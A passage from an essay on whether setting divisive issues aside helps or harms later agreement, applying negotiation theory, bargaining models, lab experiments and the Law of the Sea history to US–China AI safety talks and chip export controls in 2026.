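# Setting divisive issues aside in AI safety diplomacy: does it help or harm later agreement?

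## What it means to set an issue aside, and how to judge the result

Negotiators often leave a contested question unsettled so that they can reach agreement on others, a practice diplomats call bracketing, or setting an issue aside. Governments have done this for decades in arms control, climate and trade talks, and they now do it in talks about the safety of artificial intelligence. Whether it is wise depends a good deal on what happens to the unsettled dispute. Working together on other issues might make it easier to resolve, but the delay might also give each side time to harden its position.

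The United States and China offer a current example of setting an issue aside. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, and the two governments afterwards confirmed that they would open an official dialogue on AI. The US uses export controls, meaning government limits on selling technology abroad, to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. In the days before the summit, China's Ministry of Commerce had been attacking the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would tighten the limits on chipmaking equipment. But the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told Bloomberg TV, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting," according to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*.

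Greer was describing an omission, not an agreement between the two sides to bar the subject. Chips remained an issue between the two countries. Shortly after the leaders met, Washington cleared sales of the H200, a second-tier AI chip from the American company Nvidia, to several Chinese firms. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) listed looser chip controls among Xi's top requests when he visited Washington in September. The AI dialogue still went ahead. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its agenda included methods for testing advanced models before release, ways to keep human judgment in command, and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

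The word "bracketing" comes from treaty drafting. Delegates negotiating line by line put square brackets around any words that some party has not accepted, often with rival versions next to each other, and remove the brackets as they agree. They remove most brackets before the text opens for signature, but a few stay. The parties to the UN climate convention, for example, have run their conferences since 1995 with the rule on voting still in brackets. People now also use the word for issues that never get into a draft. Unlike a bracket in the text, a topic left off the agenda leaves no visible reminder that something is unfinished.

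### Five ways to leave a dispute unsettled

The ways of setting an issue aside differ mostly in how firmly they commit the parties to return to it. The bluntest is exclusion, where the parties leave the issue out of the agreement's scope and promise nothing further about it. The states that negotiated the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI did this with national defence.

Parties who defer an issue state that they intend to negotiate it later. In Bougainville, a region of Papua New Guinea that had fought a war over secession, the peace agreement postponed a referendum on independence for a fixed number of years, and representatives of neighbouring countries and the United Nations witnessed the agreement. Melbourne Law School's *Deferring or postponing significant issues*, a summary of a session on constitution-making, gives this example and describes ways to keep a postponed question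 open. A review clause requires the parties to reopen the question by a given date. An expiry clause, also called a sunset clause, ends a provision after a set period. India's constitution-makers instead made state boundaries easy to amend. Even so, the summary notes that a postponed issue may never be taken up again.

Deliberate ambiguity keeps the disputed issue in the text but words it so that each side can read it in its own way. The English version of UN Security Council resolution 242, from 1967, refers to Israeli withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Adding "the" before "territories" would have largely settled whether that meant all of them, but the drafters left it out.

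Under a freeze, the parties openly acknowledge their disagreement and agree that neither side's position will grow stronger or weaker while the deal lasts. For example, seven states claim parts of Antarctica, but under the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, nothing anyone does there while the treaty is in force counts for or against a claim.

The last form is a separate channel, where the parties handle the dispute in a different forum so that it does not block the current talks. The US and China have a Board of Trade for tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and a planned Board of Investment for market access. The AI dialogue can proceed whatever happens in either.

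Chips in 2026 do not fit neatly into any of these. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend keeping any further dialogue on export controls separate from the safety talks. But after the May summit, by The Next Web's account, the argument over chips moved to Congress, the Treasury and the licensing desks of the Commerce Department. Those are all American bodies, so they cannot settle anything between the two countries. For that period at least, the omission of chips looks closer to exclusion. The situation in September was less clear. Before Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported a flexible agenda that included AI, trade and rare earths, so either side had room to raise chips.

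### AI safety diplomacy and what divides it

In AI safety diplomacy, governments try to agree on ways to reduce the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The dangers include help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, failures in critical infrastructure, and systems that escape human control. The venues include the US–China dialogue; the international AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023; a network of government AI safety institutes, which started work a year later without China; and the UN, which has a scientific panel on AI. In July 2026 China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Companies take part too. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American AI developers, spoke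 to the UN Security Council in September 2026. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building up to verification, which lets governments check on each other's promises. The White House wants much less. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

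Chips are the most prominent dispute, and not only for China. Pakistan told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". There is a little common ground on military uses. Bessent announced in November that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That leaves much unsettled, since both countries already use AI in targeting and intelligence analysis, as Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* points out. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, are a difficult subject because almost all Chinese models are open-weight. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see pressure on them as a disguised way of holding back its industry. Limits on training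 produce a different split. Heads of American AI companies have asked for a slower pace, but Curi and Caputo report that the Trump administration flatly rejected the idea and China's foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering". Values are also in dispute. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", which in practice means censorship, and its police use AI for surveillance. When US officials complained in earlier talks about "misuse" of AI, including by China, they probably had surveillance, disinformation and human rights in mind, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

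### Four things that can happen next

The parties may later settle a dispute they set aside, or it may stop mattering. It may also stay stuck, with positions roughly unchanged, or get worse. It usually gets worse through entrenchment, in which interests, weapons or rules form around the unsettled question and make it harder to settle.

All four are still possible for chips. Washington and Beijing could agree on what Chinese firms may buy and on what terms. Or Chinese manufacturers could catch up, leaving little reason to negotiate over American licences. There are already hints of this. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributed the silence about chips in May partly to Beijing's reduced urgency as China pushed for self-sufficiency. Bessent also spoke in November of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, though he added that Chinese chipmakers were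 probably many years behind. A stuck dispute would look much as it does now, with controls in place, protests at each summit, and other business continuing.

There are also signs of the worse path. China issued a supply-chain regulation in April 2026 that authorises retaliation through more than fifteen agencies. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Once officials administer such rules and firms plan around them, a later negotiator has to win all of them over. The damage can also spread to what the parties did agree on. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, worries that a cycle of restrictions and counter-restrictions could undermine the AI dialogue itself.

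Sorting real cases into these four categories takes some judgment, and the answer can depend on when one looks. Bougainville held its promised referendum in 2019, and nearly 98 percent of voters chose independence. The deferral worked in the sense that the parties returned to the question when they had promised to. But the vote did not bind Papua New Guinea, so the parties began another round of negotiation over independence. A "stuck" result is also not always bad, since scientists continue to work in Antarctica even though nobody has settled who owns it.

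### Why the cause is hard to establish

When an omitted dispute turns out badly, the omission may not be the cause. Negotiators leave out the hardest issues, and hard disputes tend to go badly however they are handled.

A hypothetical example shows how far this selection problem can mislead. Negotiators face 100 mild disputes, each with an 80 percent chance of settlement within ten years, and 100 bitter ones, each with a 20 percent chance. Setting a dispute aside is assumed not to change its chance of settlement. If negotiators set aside 90 of the bitter disputes and 10 of the mild ones, about 26 of those 100 will be settled (18 bitter and 8 mild), compared with about 74 of the 100 they keep on the table (2 bitter and 72 mild). A researcher might well conclude from this gap of 48 percentage points that setting disputes aside greatly reduces the chance of settlement, even though the example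 assumes it has no effect.

The obvious remedy is to compare disputes that were equally hard to begin with, but the best evidence that a dispute was hard is often that negotiators set it aside. The bias can also make omission look more helpful than it was. If negotiators omit an issue because one side has stopped caring much about it, as MLex suggests of Beijing and chips, the dispute may fade on its own. Observers would then credit the omission for a change that, in this case, came from China's own chip production.

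Judging what was lost by leaving an issue out also requires knowing what would have happened if the parties had insisted on a package deal, in which they settle nothing until they can settle everything. Nobody can observe that outcome. The parties might have reached a full settlement, or they might equally have reached no agreement at all, with the dispute just as bitter. *Partial Agreements* (2023), a report on armed and political conflicts from the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a group that works on peace processes, argues that conditions seldom favour all-encompassing deals. If so, the fair comparison for a partial agreement is usually no agreement. But this is a claim about conflicts in general, and it cannot establish whether a full settlement was possible in a particular negotiation.

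For chips, experts' guesses about the alternative to setting the issue aside are hard to separate from their policy preferences. Brookings called trying to settle export controls in the AI dialogue a nonstarter because the Biden administration was so committed to them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the US should reject any deal that eases the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. If American officials take that advice, a wider settlement is unavailable partly because they have decided not to offer one, which does not mean it is impossible. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes a split between specialists who think a safety dialogue requires sustained or tighter controls and those who think it requires looser ones.

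The 2024 Geneva talks, where Chinese delegates did press for relief from the controls, achieved little, but they are a poor comparison because other circumstances had changed by 2026. The US had a different president, and Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Mythos could find previously unknown flaws in software, which MacCarthy and Schonander regard as the turning point for reviving the talks. Either change could explain why the second attempt got further.

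Better evidence usually comes from the details of a single case. Negotiators' records and memoirs sometimes show whether a full settlement was ever possible. The order of events also helps. If a weapon or rule appeared only after the parties postponed the question, and support for it grew while they waited, the delay is a plausible cause. This is not true of the MATCH Act, because China was already attacking the bill before the leaders met in May. Their silence about chips cannot have prompted the bill, although they may have missed a chance to slow it down.

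## Why leaving an issue out can save a deal or prevent a better one

Dropping an issue from a negotiation removes an obstacle to agreement, but it can also remove something that one side needed in return for its concessions. Which effect matters more depends on what each side stands to gain or lose on every issue.

Suppose sides 1 and 2 are negotiating over issues A and B, and we score in points what each would gain or lose compared with having no deal. Each side accepts any agreement that gives it a positive total. Settling A would give each side three points. Settling B would make side 1 lose five points and side 2 gain four. If the sides insist on settling both, side 1's total is −2, so it refuses and neither side gains anything. If they drop B, they can settle A and gain three points each.

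With different numbers, side 1 might gain six points from A and lose two from B, while side 2 loses one from A and gains four from B. Side 2 would refuse A if it were offered alone, and side 1 would refuse B. But both would accept the two together, which would give side 1 four points and side 2 three. A mediator who set B aside because side 1 disliked it would lose the agreement on A as well.

Negotiation theorists call the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal the zone of agreement. A deal is in the zone if every side's gains outweigh its losses across all the issues the deal covers. Leaving an issue out saves a deal if some side would lose overall with the issue included, but every side gains from what remains. It prevents a deal if the omitted issue was compensation for a side that would lose from what remains. A side can lose from the issue itself in either case, so its opposition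 to the issue doesn't show which case the negotiators are in. Experts who disagree about whether chip controls belong in the US–China safety talks are partly disagreeing about which case applies.

The package that works is an example of logrolling, or trade across issues, in which each side concedes what it values less in return for what it values more. Negotiators arrange such trades through issue linkage, making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another.

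It also matters whether the sides could pay each other. If the points were money, B in the failed package would be worth four to side 2 and cost side 1 five, so side 2 would never pay enough to win side 1's consent, and leaving B out would waste nothing. In the package that succeeds, B is worth two points more to side 2 than it costs side 1, and side 2 could settle it separately by paying three. But governments can seldom put a price on a military or political concession. They often have to offer a concession on another issue instead, which they cannot do if that issue has been left out of the talks.

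An early deal can also affect the dispute it leaves out. Suppose A is again worth three points to each side, but side 1 now loses only two points on B, while side 2 still gains four. The sides can agree on A alone or on both issues, and side 1 would rather settle A and leave B for later. Once it has A, it has no reason to accept a loss on B, so B stays unresolved. Side 1 could promise to give way later, but it would then do better to break the promise. Side 2 could instead hold out for both issues, if it can convince side 1 that it would give up its three points from A rather than settle A alone.

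| Situation | A (side 1, side 2) | B (side 1, side 2) | Both together | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B costs side 1 too much | +3, +3 | −5, +4 | −2, +7 | A alone |
| Each side needs the other issue | +6, −1 | −2, +4 | +4, +3 | Both together |
| Side 1 could afford B but would rather not | +3, +3 | −2, +4 | +1, +7 | A alone, or both together |

In *Negotiation arithmetic*, the American negotiation scholar James Sebenius (1983) pointed out that negotiators can often choose which issues and parties to include, and that this choice can decide the outcome. Researchers had often taken both the issues and the parties as given. Drawing on international cases, Sebenius argued that adding or subtracting an issue can create or enlarge a zone of agreement, or shrink or destroy one. It can also benefit only the side with the power to force the change. Side 2 would gain in this way if it forced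 issue B into a deal that side 1 could accept but did not want.

Sebenius also warned that this arithmetic can fail in real negotiations. The issues may interact in ways nobody foresaw. The examples above assume, for instance, that the value of B does not depend on how the sides settle A. A longer agenda also takes more time and information to negotiate.

As with chips, it is often unclear whether a deal was ever possible. Sebenius and Singh examined this question for the nuclear talks with Iran, after several years of diplomacy had produced no agreement. The answer depends on the assumptions they set out about each side's interests, the possible deals and what each side could expect without one.

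Negotiators can also divide an issue into parts that they can trade or drop. *Cogito, Ergo Contraho*, an article on creative agreements, illustrates this "unbundling" with the negotiations between Egypt and Israel over the Sinai peninsula. A dispute about how much land each would get left no room for a trade, because one side could gain land only if the other lost it. But Egypt mainly wanted sovereignty and Israel mainly wanted security, so Israel returned the land and Egypt agreed to demilitarise it. They needed to keep both parts in the negotiation, because Israel would have had much less reason to return the land if they had set security aside as too difficult.

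### The Law of the Sea package

The UN talks on the law of the sea are a good test of a large package deal. Conferences in 1958 and 1960 failed to agree on how far a country's territorial waters could extend (United Nations, 2014). For a third conference, which ran from 1973 to 1982, governments decided that the problems of the oceans were too closely connected to handle separately, and they wrote the idea of a package deal into the rules of procedure.

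In the Law of the Sea negotiations, coastal states wanted control over nearby fish and oil, naval powers wanted free passage for their ships, and developing countries wanted a share of the minerals on the deep seabed. Few of these groups would have given way without getting something back. The United Nations' account of the convention explains that each state could accept clauses it disliked as part of a package that benefited it overall. *The Marooned Law of the Sea Treaty* (ADST, 2016), a history from an American association of diplomats, describes a treaty in 17 parts that limited territorial waters to 12 miles, gave coastal states economic zones of up to 200 miles, and called for transfers of technology and wealth to developing countries. The package therefore settled the question of territorial waters, which both earlier conferences had failed to do.

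It also took nine years. In 1991, as governments began negotiating over climate change, Sebenius warned them against repeating the procedure. In a passage that the blog post *Sebenius on climate change* (2011) reproduces, he wrote that four features of the earlier talks had "virtually guaranteed" their length. Almost every country took part, they tried to decide everything by consensus, the agenda was comprehensive, and they aimed for a single package deal. These features make each other worse, because under consensus every additional country is another possible veto, and in a package deal an objection to one clause holds up all the others. Sebenius was especially worried about blocking coalitions. According to the blog post, he argued that a comprehensive package maximises the number of opponents its supporters must overcome at once.

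Spector (1992) gave similar advice in *International Environmental Negotiation*, a summary of a two-year study of environmental talks. Trying to solve every part of a complex problem in one framework can be "a formula for delay", and negotiators may do better with a series of smaller agreements that they can revise, as they did in the ozone treaties. Sebenius was one of the study's 17 participants, so this is not independent support for his view. Spector adds that linking environmental protection to economic development affects more domestic interests, which may make the resulting agreement harder to ratify.

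The seabed terms caused the most trouble in the Law of the Sea talks. An overwhelming majority of countries signed the convention, but Italy, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany were among those that rejected the new regime in 1982. In *Making Rules for Governing Global Commons*, Bräuninger and König (2000) tried to explain the rejections by looking at how these states wanted decisions about mining to be made. Countries with mining companies were bound to worry about a body in which developing countries could outvote them.

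Governments eventually fixed the package by renegotiating the seabed question separately. Informal consultations began in July 1990 and led to a new agreement four years later. One delegate called it a "package of compromises", according to UN General Assembly records (1994). The new agreement dropped the compulsory transfer of mining technology and the limits on production. It also let groups of states with large interests in the minerals block decisions in the council of the International Seabed Authority, which the convention set up to oversee mining in international waters. By 2016, 167 countries and the European Union had joined the convention.

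The United States was not one of them. It signed the revision in July 1994, subject to ratification, and the president sent the texts to the Senate that October, as the U.S. Senate's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1994) records. The Senate never approved them. The Clinton administration still decided to recognise and abide by the convention's terms, according to David and Digeser, in *The United States and the Law of the Sea Treaty*. This shows a weakness in package deals, which work only if a state that refuses the part it dislikes also loses the part it wants. American ships could keep using the navigation rules because other countries followed them anyway, so the United States had less reason to accept the mining terms.

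The package was supposed to settle everything, but it left the detailed mining rules for later, and the dispute over mining has since returned. The Seabed Authority has still not adopted rules for commercial mining, and its council put them off again in July 2026, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) describes how the United States has begun to license mining in the Pacific under its own law. By October, the areas under American claims rivalled those licensed by the Authority in size, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. One applicant, the Canadian firm The Metals Company, expects an American decision on its permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining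 Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

No one can be sure that a narrower treaty would have done better. Without the seabed terms, governments might have finished sooner and kept the United States in, but developing countries might then have refused to give the naval powers what they wanted. The 1994 revision suggests a middle course, in which governments use a package to get most of an agreement and later renegotiate the part that important countries reject. That took twelve years and still did not bring in the United States.

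### When the sides hide what they want

The arithmetic so far assumes that both sides know all the numbers. Negotiators usually know their own but have to guess the other side's, and each has an incentive to exaggerate how much a concession would hurt them. Bargainers often settle issues one by one, even though this rules out useful trades across issues. In *All in good time*, Heifetz and Ponsati (2007) showed that hidden information can make this a sensible choice, for two reasons.

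One reason to leave an issue out is that a package may tie a good deal on one issue to a bad deal on another, when some parties do not know that settling the second issue would bring no overall gain. Suppose settling issue A would gain each side three points. Settling issue B would gain side 2 four points, but side 1 would lose either five points or one. Side 2 does not know which, and thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the loss is one point. Side 2 cannot find out by asking, because side 1 would claim the larger loss either way.

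If side 2 makes a final offer covering both issues, it gets seven points when the cost is low and nothing when the cost is high, an average of about 2.3. Offering A alone guarantees it three points, so it does better to leave B out. It would offer both only if it thought the chance of a low cost was above three in seven, and that offer would sometimes destroy a deal on A that both sides wanted.

The other reason is delay. When the sides doubt each other's claims about what they can accept, holding out is one of the few ways to make such a claim believable. Holding out takes time, and if the negotiators have tied an easy issue to a hard one, the easy issue has to wait too. *The Game of Negotiations*, a paper on the order in which bargainers take up issues, uses these terms in a similar way, calling an issue easy if the parties have complete information about it and can agree quickly, and hard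 if they may have to bargain for a long time.

The final-offer example is much simpler than the game that Heifetz and Ponsati analysed. In their game, the bargainers set the agenda themselves by choosing when to signal that they are willing to discuss or make offers on one issue or on a bundle. They may well choose to go issue by issue, which is a reason to doubt that negotiators who set a dispute aside are merely avoiding it. But this doesn't show that the dispute will be easier to settle later, since side 1 may be just as reluctant to reveal its true costs then.

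### Holding something back for the later dispute

The parties can also settle part of the easy issue now and keep the rest to trade when the hard issue comes up. In *Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, Acharya and Ortner (2013) worked out when this is worth doing.

In Acharya and Ortner's model, two sides must divide two pies, X and Y. X is available now. Y becomes available later, perhaps because the issue is not yet ripe for discussion. In each period until then, Y has a chance *p* of arriving in the next one. Side 1 values a share of Y at a fraction *r* of the same share of X, where *r* is between 0 and 1, and Side 2 has the opposite priorities. The lower *r* is, the more their priorities differ. A number *δ*, also between 0 and 1, measures their patience. A gain in the next period is worth *δ* times the same gain today.

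In each period a coin toss decides which side makes an offer. The offer may divide everything available or only some of it, and the other side accepts or refuses. When Y arrives, the sides settle all of Y and whatever remains of X together. Neither side can commit to a division of Y before it arrives.

Suppose they have already settled all of X when Y arrives. They will then divide Y about evenly, which is wasteful, since side 1 gets half of something it cares little about. If they have kept some of X, side 1 can take most or all of it and let side 2 have more of Y. Both can gain from this trade, but they have to wait for it. To compare the benefit with the cost of waiting, Acharya and Ortner define

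φ = *p* − ((1 − *δ*)/*δ*) × (2*r*²/(1 − *r*²)).

If φ is above zero, the sides hold part of X back. This is more likely when Y will probably arrive soon, when the sides are patient and when their priorities differ a lot. If φ is below zero, they settle all of X at once and deal with Y when it comes. When they do hold something back, the share of X that they leave unsettled is

λ = *rδ*/(2 − *δ*).

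They stop saving X at λ because the benefit of saving more is then too small to justify the wait. Up to λ, each extra bit of X they save lets side 1 give up more of Y, whoever makes the offer. Beyond λ, side 1 already gives up all of Y when side 2 makes the offer, so saving more of X improves the trade only when side 1 makes the offer.

If *δ* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.5, each side loses 5 percent of a gain's value by waiting one period and cares half as much about its less important issue as about the other. The term subtracted from *p* is then (0.05/0.95) × (0.5/0.75), or about 0.035. If the chance of Y arriving in each period is higher than that, the sides leave about 45 percent of X unsettled (0.475/1.05). When the chance is 0.035, Y takes more than 28 periods to arrive on average. The delay then destroys an average of about 60 percent of the value of what they hold back, and the prospect of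 a trade just makes up for that loss.

They will wait so long because the trade is worth a lot to side 2. If the whole of each side's preferred issue is worth one point to that side, dividing that 45 percent of X evenly today would give side 1 about 0.23 and side 2 about 0.11. Keeping it until Y arrives raises side 1's expected payoff by the same 0.23 but side 2's by 0.45, before any discount for waiting. Side 1 also gets the larger share of the part of X that they settle now, since it has more to gain from delay and can bargain harder.

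Waiting is harder to justify when the sides have similar priorities. With *r* at 0.8 and the same patience, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of Y arriving in each period exceeds about 0.19. When waiting is worthwhile, the share of X that the sides hold back grows in proportion to the size of Y. With *r* at 0.5, they settle nothing until Y arrives if Y is more than about 2.2 times as large as X. The sides may also have trouble if they cannot divide X. In an earlier version of the model, where every offer had to cover everything available, the sides in some cases settled all of X at once even though they would have held part of it back if they could.

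This argument depends on nobody being able to commit in advance to a division of Y, an assumption Acharya and Ortner call "crucial". If the sides could make a binding promise, they would agree at the start on how to divide both X and Y. Holding back part of X is a substitute for that promise. Side 2 does not have to trust side 1 to give way on Y, because side 1 still wants the rest of X in return. Side 1 had no such incentive when it took all of A and later refused B.

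The assumption is reasonable for many disputes between governments, which have few ways to force each other to keep a promise about future concessions. It suggests that an incomplete first agreement may be better for later bargaining than one that settles the easy issue entirely. But the model leaves out much of what makes setting an issue aside risky. In the model, the sides know each other's priorities, and Y is certain to arrive, doesn't change before then, and is settled as soon as it does. If a dispute becomes entrenched while the parties wait, the part of X they held back may no longer be enough to secure a settlement.

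### What the laboratory experiments found

Psychologists have tested whether negotiators are more likely to find a good trade when they discuss issues together. In *Negotiation in small groups*, Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman (1989) asked groups of three people to agree on three issues. Groups that took the issues one at a time were less likely to reach mutually beneficial agreements than groups that negotiated them as a package. They did worst when they also decided by majority vote, perhaps because two members could outvote the third on one issue without needing anything from that person on the next. In a similar experiment, reported in *Group negotiation*, groups that needed unanimity were better at combining their members' interests than groups that voted by majority.

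*The Impact of Consideration of Issues and Motivational Orientation On Group Negotiation* (Weingart, Bennett and Brett, 1993) reports two studies with groups of four. They tested whether groups negotiated better when they considered the issues together rather than one at a time, and when members were cooperative rather than self-interested. In the first study (n = 84), considering the issues together improved outcomes and made agreement more likely. A cooperative attitude also improved outcomes.

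The second study recorded how the groups negotiated and found that those considering the issues together exchanged more information and better understood each other's priorities. But cooperative groups overcame the disadvantage of taking issues one at a time. Their members trusted each other more, argued less and returned each other's concessions, so a person who gave way on an early issue could apparently expect something back on a later one. This is encouraging for negotiators who set a dispute aside only if they already have that kind of relationship.

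Negotiators who distrust each other may have a greater need for offers that cover several issues. Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*, combined 42 samples covering 1,728 pairs of negotiators. Pairs that made more multi-issue offers tended to achieve higher joint gains (a correlation of 0.31), while pairs that made more single-issue offers tended to achieve lower ones (−0.23). Yao and colleagues also studied 48 pairs of Chinese senior managers and found that those with low trust made more multi-issue offers than those with high trust. Such offers can reveal priorities that neither side states directly. If one side keeps improving its offer on one issue but refuses to move on another, the other side can work out which matters more to it. Single-issue offers don't allow this comparison, so taking a subject off the agenda may also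 make it harder to learn what the other side would accept in exchange for it.

These findings carry over to states only in part. Most of the research uses pairs, while states negotiate in teams, often with many other states. Schei (2008), in *Are individualistic orientations collectively valuable*, points out that information, relationships and procedures all become more complicated with three or more negotiators. Yao and colleagues had just one sample of teams negotiating with teams, in which the correlation between multi-issue offers and joint gains was close to zero, and none with several parties. The use of students is a less serious concern, because Yao and colleagues found the correlation in samples of executives too. It was also about as strong in non-Western samples as in Western ones.

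The design of the exercises also favours packages. Researchers usually write the scoring so that participants can gain by trading across issues, then see whether they find the trade. A dispute like the one in which side 1 lost five points on B and side 2 gained only four would not make a suitable exercise. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people miss trades when they take issues one at a time, but they cannot show how often real disputes contain such trades. The closest evidence from governments comes from farm trade, where linking agriculture to other sectors seems to have helped negotiators open protected markets.

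Negotiating issues one at a time is also much less drastic than setting one aside. Participants in these experiments get to every issue within a single session, and their scores don't change, so positions have no time to become entrenched.

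## Whether a first agreement builds trust for the next

People who favour setting a dispute aside often argue that agreeing on easier matters first will build the trust needed for the hard one. "Trust" can mean several things here, and a first agreement may produce some without the others. Suppose the United States and China agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Each government would learn something about whether the other keeps its word, and the officials who handled the alerts would get to know each other. The two countries might set up a joint office that would still exist when they turned to another subject. Companies that came to rely on the alerts might press both governments to keep cooperating.

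These benefits may not carry over to the hard dispute. A government may report accidents promptly because it has nothing to lose by doing so, and still break a promise about military AI. Working relationships can help a good deal, as they did for the cooperative groups in the experiments by Weingart, Bennett and Brett. But officials change jobs, and the United States and China have more than once suspended a dialogue over an unrelated dispute.

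### Why an easy promise reveals little

The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out when a first step should build trust, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). A government that wants lasting cooperation and one that plans to cheat later may both sign an agreement that requires no sacrifice, so other governments can't tell them apart by their signatures. A step is reassuring only if a trustworthy government would risk taking it and an untrustworthy one would find the sacrifice too great. Kydd applied this to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. In 1988, for example, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops without waiting for the West to do the same. A Soviet leader planning an attack would have had much more to lose from such a cut.

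*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) turned Kydd's two-round model into a laboratory game with simple payoffs. In each round, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both defect, each gets one point, worth 33 cents. If both cooperate, a "benign" player gets three points and a "hostile" player two. If only one defects, the defector gets two points if benign and three if hostile, and the cooperator gets nothing. Players know their own type, but only the probability *t* that the other is benign. The first-round payoffs are multiplied by a number *α*, so a low *α* means that the first round matters little compared with the second.

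A hostile player loses *α* points by cooperating in the first round, whatever the other player does. But cooperating may fool a benign player into cooperating in the second round, when the hostile player can defect and get three points instead of one. Since this works only on a benign player, it gains the hostile player 2*t* points on average. If *α* is below 2*t*, hostile players will therefore be tempted to cooperate in the first round, so cooperating then doesn't show that a player is benign.

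A benign player gains *α* by cooperating with another benign player in the first round, and loses *α* by cooperating with a hostile one. Two benign players who have recognised each other also get two extra points each in the second round. Cooperating is worth the risk if *t*(*α* + 2) is greater than (1 − *t*)*α*. When *t* is below one half, *α* has to be below 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

If there is a one-in-three chance that the other player is benign, the first round can separate the two types when *α* is between about 0.67 and 2. If the chance is one in ten, *α* has to be between 0.20 and 0.25. Kydd's main result is that a suitable first step always exists, however little the players trust each other. But the range becomes very narrow when trust is low, and governments can't measure the stakes of an agreement anywhere near that precisely.

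A joint statement that humans should control AI has a very low *α*, since a government that intended to ignore it would lose little by signing. Letting foreign inspectors into a data centre would reveal far more, because a government with something to hide would have much to lose. But it might also be too risky for an honest government that wanted to protect its secrets. Negotiators who set disputes aside tend to leave out the issues on which a government could gain most by cheating, so the remaining agreement may put too little at stake to reveal much about either side.

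Observers may also give an easy agreement too much credit. In the model, if *t* is above one half, benign players will cooperate in the second round even when they have learned nothing from the first. An observer who saw an easy agreement followed by a harder one might conclude that the first had built trust, when the players had trusted each other enough all along.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, using several values of *α* and *t*. Benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes, compared with nearly 85 percent at the highest. Benign pairs were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd's argument predicts. But when *t* was one in three, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time at intermediate stakes, though the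 model implies that well-chosen stakes should have let them succeed. This is a fairly serious shortfall, because Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions to favour cooperation. People who start out distrustful seem slow to take a risk even when it would be worthwhile.

Something similar may happen with voters. *The Price of Peace* (2020) reports two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly signals most persuaded the people who least needed reassurance, so opinion became more polarised. A Chinese concession on AI might likewise persuade American officials who already favour a deal, but not the members of Congress who would have to accept the next one.

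A promise that is easy to make may still be evidence of a government's intentions. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) presents a model in which governments reassure each other simply by keeping up a cooperative public stance. A hostile government can do this only by making its real policy in secret, and secrecy is a burden. The argument seems stronger for a stance maintained over years than for a single signature.

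The other argument, from *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, is that a leader's statement of intent can be fully credible if domestic firms under intense competition make sufficiently costly changes because they expect cooperation. A leader who then cheated would leave those firms with losses. On chips, however, Chinese firms are adjusting in the opposite direction by preparing to do without American suppliers.

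### What partial peace agreements show

Some of the best statistics on whether early agreements help later ones come from civil wars. Negotiators often sign partial agreements, for example on a ceasefire or human rights, before they attempt a full settlement. IFIT recommends a series of these agreements to "shrink the conflict" when nobody can end it outright.

In 2025 Madhav Joshi, Matthew Hauenstein and Jason Quinn published a study in the *Journal of Peace Research* on whether partial peace agreements helped the parties carry out comprehensive ones. They examined 236 partial agreements and 42 comprehensive ones, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Partial peace deals may facilitate comprehensive accords*. They used an expanded version of a dataset that Joshi, Quinn and Regan (2015) introduced in *Annualized implementation data on comprehensive intrastate peace accords, 1989–2012*.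 The original dataset followed 51 kinds of provision for up to ten years after each signing.

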